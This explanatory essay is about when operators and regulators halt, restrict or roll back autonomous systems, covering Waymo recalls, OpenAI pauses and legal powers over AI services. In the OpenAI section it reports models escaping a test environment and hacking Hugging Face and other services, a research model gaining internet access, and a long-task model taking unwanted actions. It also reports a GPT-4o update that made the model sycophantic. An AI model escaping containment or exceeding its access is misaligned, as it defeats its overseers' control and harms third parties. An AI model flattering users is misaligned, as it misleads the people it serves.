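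Waymo's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), gives the details of the first stops. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) gives the later counts.

Two incidents led to the ban, according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). On November 5, three cars drove into a construction zone, and the next day a car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic. The DMV called the freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering active construction zones.

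The ban covers only California, but Aguilar Prieto (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* that Waymo stopped public freeway rides everywhere on the same day, which affected five of its 13 operating areas. City rides continued, as did freeway tests with a specialist behind the wheel.

Waymo called the events "largely isolated incidents", and nobody was hurt. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the DMV saw a pattern that earlier corrections had not fixed. The DMV has the better argument, because a defect that survives two rounds of fixes suggests that the company hasn't understood its cause, even though eleven events in 40 days might be few for the distance driven.

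Waymo filed two recalls on November 19, each covering 4,488 vehicles. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the recall over closed lanes had no permanent remedy yet, so the cars are to stay off freeways in the interim. The other recall concerned police directing traffic by hand. In one collision, a Waymo had followed an officer's directions, but then something briefly blocked the officer from view. Waymo had finished the software update for this problem on November 6, nearly two weeks before it filed the recall. A software recall can therefore be mostly a legal record of a repair already made, and its date is a poor guide to when the danger began or ended.

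### The school-bus fix

Waymo's earlier recall over school buses shows how hard it is to confirm that a fix has worked. US drivers generally have to stay stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing. In September 2025, Waymo widely deployed a software release that changed how its cars predicted other road users' behavior. Some cars stopped for a bus, wrongly concluded that they were in its way, and drove on.

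NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), also filed by Waymo, dates the first known event to September 22. Engineers found the cause in October while investigating why cars were passing stopped buses more often, but the filing doesn't mention an alarm threshold. Waymo updated the cars between November 5 and 17. Its safety board decided on a recall on December 2, after comparing the cars' rate with the rate at which human drivers pass buses illegally. This comparison is the closest any of these companies is known to have come to a numerical standard, but the filing gives neither rate.

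Waymo kept its service running from the first known event to the end of the update. NHTSA had put the fleet's driving at about two million miles a week, so it drove roughly 16 million miles in that period.

Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry on November 9, 2026, into whether Waymo's fix for the violations was adequate for 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said every car had the update. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transportation accidents, is separately examining incidents in Austin in January 2026.

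Austin's school district counted 19 violations, but calculating a failure rate also requires the number of stopped buses the cars encountered. Showing that a car wrongly passes no more than one stopped bus in 1,000 would take 3,000 encounters without a violation. The cars meet hardly any school buses in summer, so going from June to August without an incident would be almost no evidence that the fix worked.

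### An aviation deadline for a robotaxi defect

The formula that European regulators use for defective aircraft can show how quickly a robotaxi defect might need attention, although no road regulator has adopted it. Suppose a defect causes 10⁻⁶ deaths per vehicle-hour. The limit for each vehicle is

1.5 × 10⁻⁴ ÷ 10⁻⁶ = 150 hours

or ten days at 15 hours a day. But Waymo's 4,488 vehicles would together run about 67,000 hours a day at that pace, so the fleet would reach the cap of 0.1 expected deaths in

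0.1 ÷ (10⁻⁶ × 67,000) ≈ 1.5 days

If the company waited the full ten days, it could expect 0.67 deaths. Claims Journal also mentions reports that Waymo plans a fleet of 20,000 cars. A fleet that size would reach the cap in eight hours, so its operator would need to be able to stop or restrict the cars before engineers had found the cause.

The aviation cap is measured in catastrophes, and an airliner crash can kill a hundred people or more. If regulators translated 0.1 airliner crashes into ten expected deaths, the fleet cap would allow about five months of operation, so the ten-day limit for each vehicle would apply first. A road regulator would have to choose its own cap.

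It would also have to estimate how often an incident leads to a death. Waymo's 11 closed-lane events killed nobody. If one such event in 1,000 kills someone, the fleet reaches 0.1 expected deaths after 100 events, which would take about a year at the autumn's pace. At one in 100, it reaches that level after ten events, a number Waymo had already passed. At one in ten, a single event is enough. The 11 events are too few to show which rate is right, because even at one in ten there would be a 31% chance of no deaths.

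### Four stops at OpenAI

OpenAI's reversal of an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, is the clearest example of an AI company withdrawing a public release. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and endorsed their doubts, anger or rash plans. OpenAI finished releasing it on April 25, 2025. Two days later it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on April 28 it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

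In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May, OpenAI explained that its test scores and a small user trial had favored the update. Some expert testers had felt something was off, but the company had no test for sycophancy. It had also trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People may rate flattery highly, so an alarm based on user dissatisfaction might never have gone off.

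OpenAI's three known stops in 2026 concerned models under development or in use by its own staff.

| Stop | Trigger | Did the public lose anything? | What OpenAI changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Complaints and the company's review of early use | Yes, the new version of the model | Restored the old version |
| Internal model for long tasks, reported July 2026 | Unwanted actions that earlier tests had missed | No | Added tests, monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and more control for users |
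| Some training, August 2026 | A break-in by its models, and signs of dangerous hacking ability in a new one | No | Isolated code more strictly and limited network access |
| Training and evaluation of the most capable models, September 20 to October 1, 2026 | A research model gained limited internet access | No | Cut live internet access from frontier training |

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the July case, after which the company restored only limited access. The August pause followed an incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also attributes the pause to early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. Fortune's *OpenAI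 says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that work on customer products continued during the pause.

ChatGPT stayed online during the September pause. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that a central system can now stop a training job's output within 35 seconds of an order. That is much faster than the day it took to restore GPT-4o, but a training job has no customers who need to be switched to an older version.

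None of the four stops depended on a failure rate. Waiting to calculate one after the escapes would have made little sense, since a single escape proves that the containment can fail. A rate would be more useful for a fault like sycophancy, where OpenAI could have compared the share of flattering answers before and after the update.

### Who can order an AI service to stop

The European Commission has the broadest standing power. Since August 2026, it has been able to use Article 93 of the AI Act to ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. National authorities can also order an AI system off the market if it poses a risk and breaks the Act, but this power is limited until the postponed rules for high-risk systems start to apply.

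On March 30, 2023, Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI under European data protection law to stop processing Italians' personal data, and the company blocked ChatGPT in Italy. OpenAI restored access on April 28 after publishing clearer privacy information, adding an age check and giving people a way to keep their data out of training. The regulator's concerns included false information about people and children's exposure to unsuitable answers, but its order set no limit on how often either could happen.

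The United States has no general law for suspending an unsafe AI service. Agencies can use powers meant for other purposes:

- NHTSA can order the recall of a defective vehicle, and the FDA can act against a dangerous medical device.
- The Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, can seek orders against unfair or deceptive practices. Under a 2023 settlement, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid had to stop using facial recognition for surveillance for five years.
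- The Commerce Department can use export controls. On June 12, 2026, it forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1, as Lawfare reported that October in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*.

The Anthropic case shows that the federal government can use export controls to take a leading model out of service. But export controls exist to protect national security, so they would be an awkward way to deal with a chatbot that gives lethal dosing advice. California's and New York's laws on frontier models rely mainly on civil penalties.

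Three proposals in Congress would give the federal government more direct power to block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026): the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. The MONITOR Act would also require developers of advanced models to get approval before release. None had become law by early December 2026, and most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only 18 months after passage.

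### Rollback, narrower use and shutdown

| Measure | Suits a defect that... | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Rollback to an earlier version | arrived with an update | The old version may have faults of its own |
| Narrower use | appears only in conditions the operator can recognize | The system may fail to notice that it is in those conditions |
| Full shutdown | could appear anywhere, or has an unknown cause | Everyone loses the service, including people it was helping |

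A rollback is usually the quickest of the three to plan, because the earlier version already has a service record. It might have worked for the school bus problem, since the fault appeared only with one software release. Waymo wrote a new fix instead and didn't explain why in its filing. It may have done so because a rollback would also have removed improvements made in the same release. For the freeway closures, the first recall covered software going back to March 2022, so Waymo had no obviously safe version to restore.

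Restricting use worked in November because a car's software can usually detect whether its route includes a freeway. Waymo had taken the same approach to flooded roads earlier in the year, when NHTSA recorded tighter weather limits and new maps as the interim remedy. Restricting a chatbot is harder. A company could block questions about medicine doses, but the filter would miss users who describe the problem without naming a drug.

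Companies sometimes refuse even small restrictions. Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop driving around pick-up and drop-off times, and said the company refused, according to techyes' *Waymo school buses probe*. If those periods added up to three hours each school day, the restriction would have covered about 9% of the week in one city. That seems a small loss of service for avoiding most encounters with loading school buses until the fix had a track record.

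Developers who publish a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, give up all three options. Even if they release a safer version, they can't make anyone delete the old one.

### The harm of stopping

If Waymo stopped its whole fleet for a week and people drove the same distance themselves, more of them would probably get hurt. The fleet covers about 3.9 million miles a week. At the rates in Waymo's own comparison, 0.67 injury crashes per million miles against 3.77 for human drivers, the replacement driving would cause

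3.9 × (3.77 − 0.67) ≈ 12 extra injury crashes

This is an upper estimate, because some of those miles are empty trips between passengers and some riders would take a bus or stay home. Even so, a full suspension would need to prevent a similar amount of harm to be worthwhile. Nobody outside Waymo can do this calculation for the freeway ban, because the published comparisons exclude freeways.

A sudden stop can also be dangerous. California requires that remote workers be able to immobilize a driverless car. If they immobilized a whole fleet in traffic, they could block as many streets as the San Francisco power cut did. Unless every minute of driving is dangerous, it is safer to refuse new passengers, let current trips finish and send the cars back to their depots.

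Software agents need a similar procedure. If an operator cuts off an agent halfway through moving a company's records, some records may be duplicated and others missing. The operator should know which tasks can stop immediately and which need to finish or be reversed.

Italy's ban on ChatGPT let researchers measure what people lose when a chatbot is suspended. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky first reported in 2023 that the output of Italian programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub fell by about half for two working days, then recovered. People also made more use of tools that get around internet blocks. In a later version with many more programmers, less experienced users briefly produced more, while experienced ones became less productive on routine tasks. The short interruption therefore seems to have done programmers little harm. But chatbots were much newer then, and some other users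 have more to lose. A person who relies on a chatbot during a mental health crisis may have nobody else to talk to at that hour, so even a justified shutdown should leave a page with a crisis line and other sources of help.

### What it should take to restart

Waymo began updating its software on June 16 and resumed freeway driving nine days later. The 13 events behind the recall had happened within 38 days, so about three would be expected in nine days at the old rate. Nine days without another event might therefore seem enough evidence for a restart, since by the rule of three it would give 95% confidence that the rate had fallen.

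But the events came on only three dates. If an assessor counts three triggers instead of 13 events, reaching the same confidence takes up to 38 days of normal freeway driving. Showing a tenfold improvement could take a year. Waymo could have gathered that evidence only by driving on freeways, so it had to rely on tests.

Staged tests are quicker. If a car stays out of 300 varied lane closures in a row, the rule of three supports a failure rate below 1% per closure. The staged closures need to resemble the ones the car drove into, including any it entered while swerving to avoid another hazard. Waymo's continuing freeway tests with specialists on board can also supply real closures, if the company counts every time a specialist has to intervene.

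Engineers can also make a repeated failure less harmful, as Boeing did by putting the 787's battery in a steel box. The June update made cars slow down when they detected a possible construction zone, and Waymo gave remote workers more ability to help. These measures can protect road workers even if the main fix fails, but only if the car detects that something is wrong.

OpenAI restarted its August training in stages. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the company assessed individual workloads before letting them resume, and kept many paused until it moved them to more secure systems. A consumer service could also return in stages, starting with a small share of users and the uses with the best evidence of safety. The operator would decide in advance how many incidents would end the trial, so that it couldn't explain them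 away later.

Someone other than the operator should also check the evidence. In June, Waymo decided for itself that its cars were ready for freeways. This time, the California DMV has to agree before the cars return to the state's freeways. Potter reports that the DMV wants proof that they can reliably detect construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, but the agency has not published a failure rate that it would accept as reliable. Its order applies only in California, so Waymo doesn't need its approval to resume freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami or Austin.
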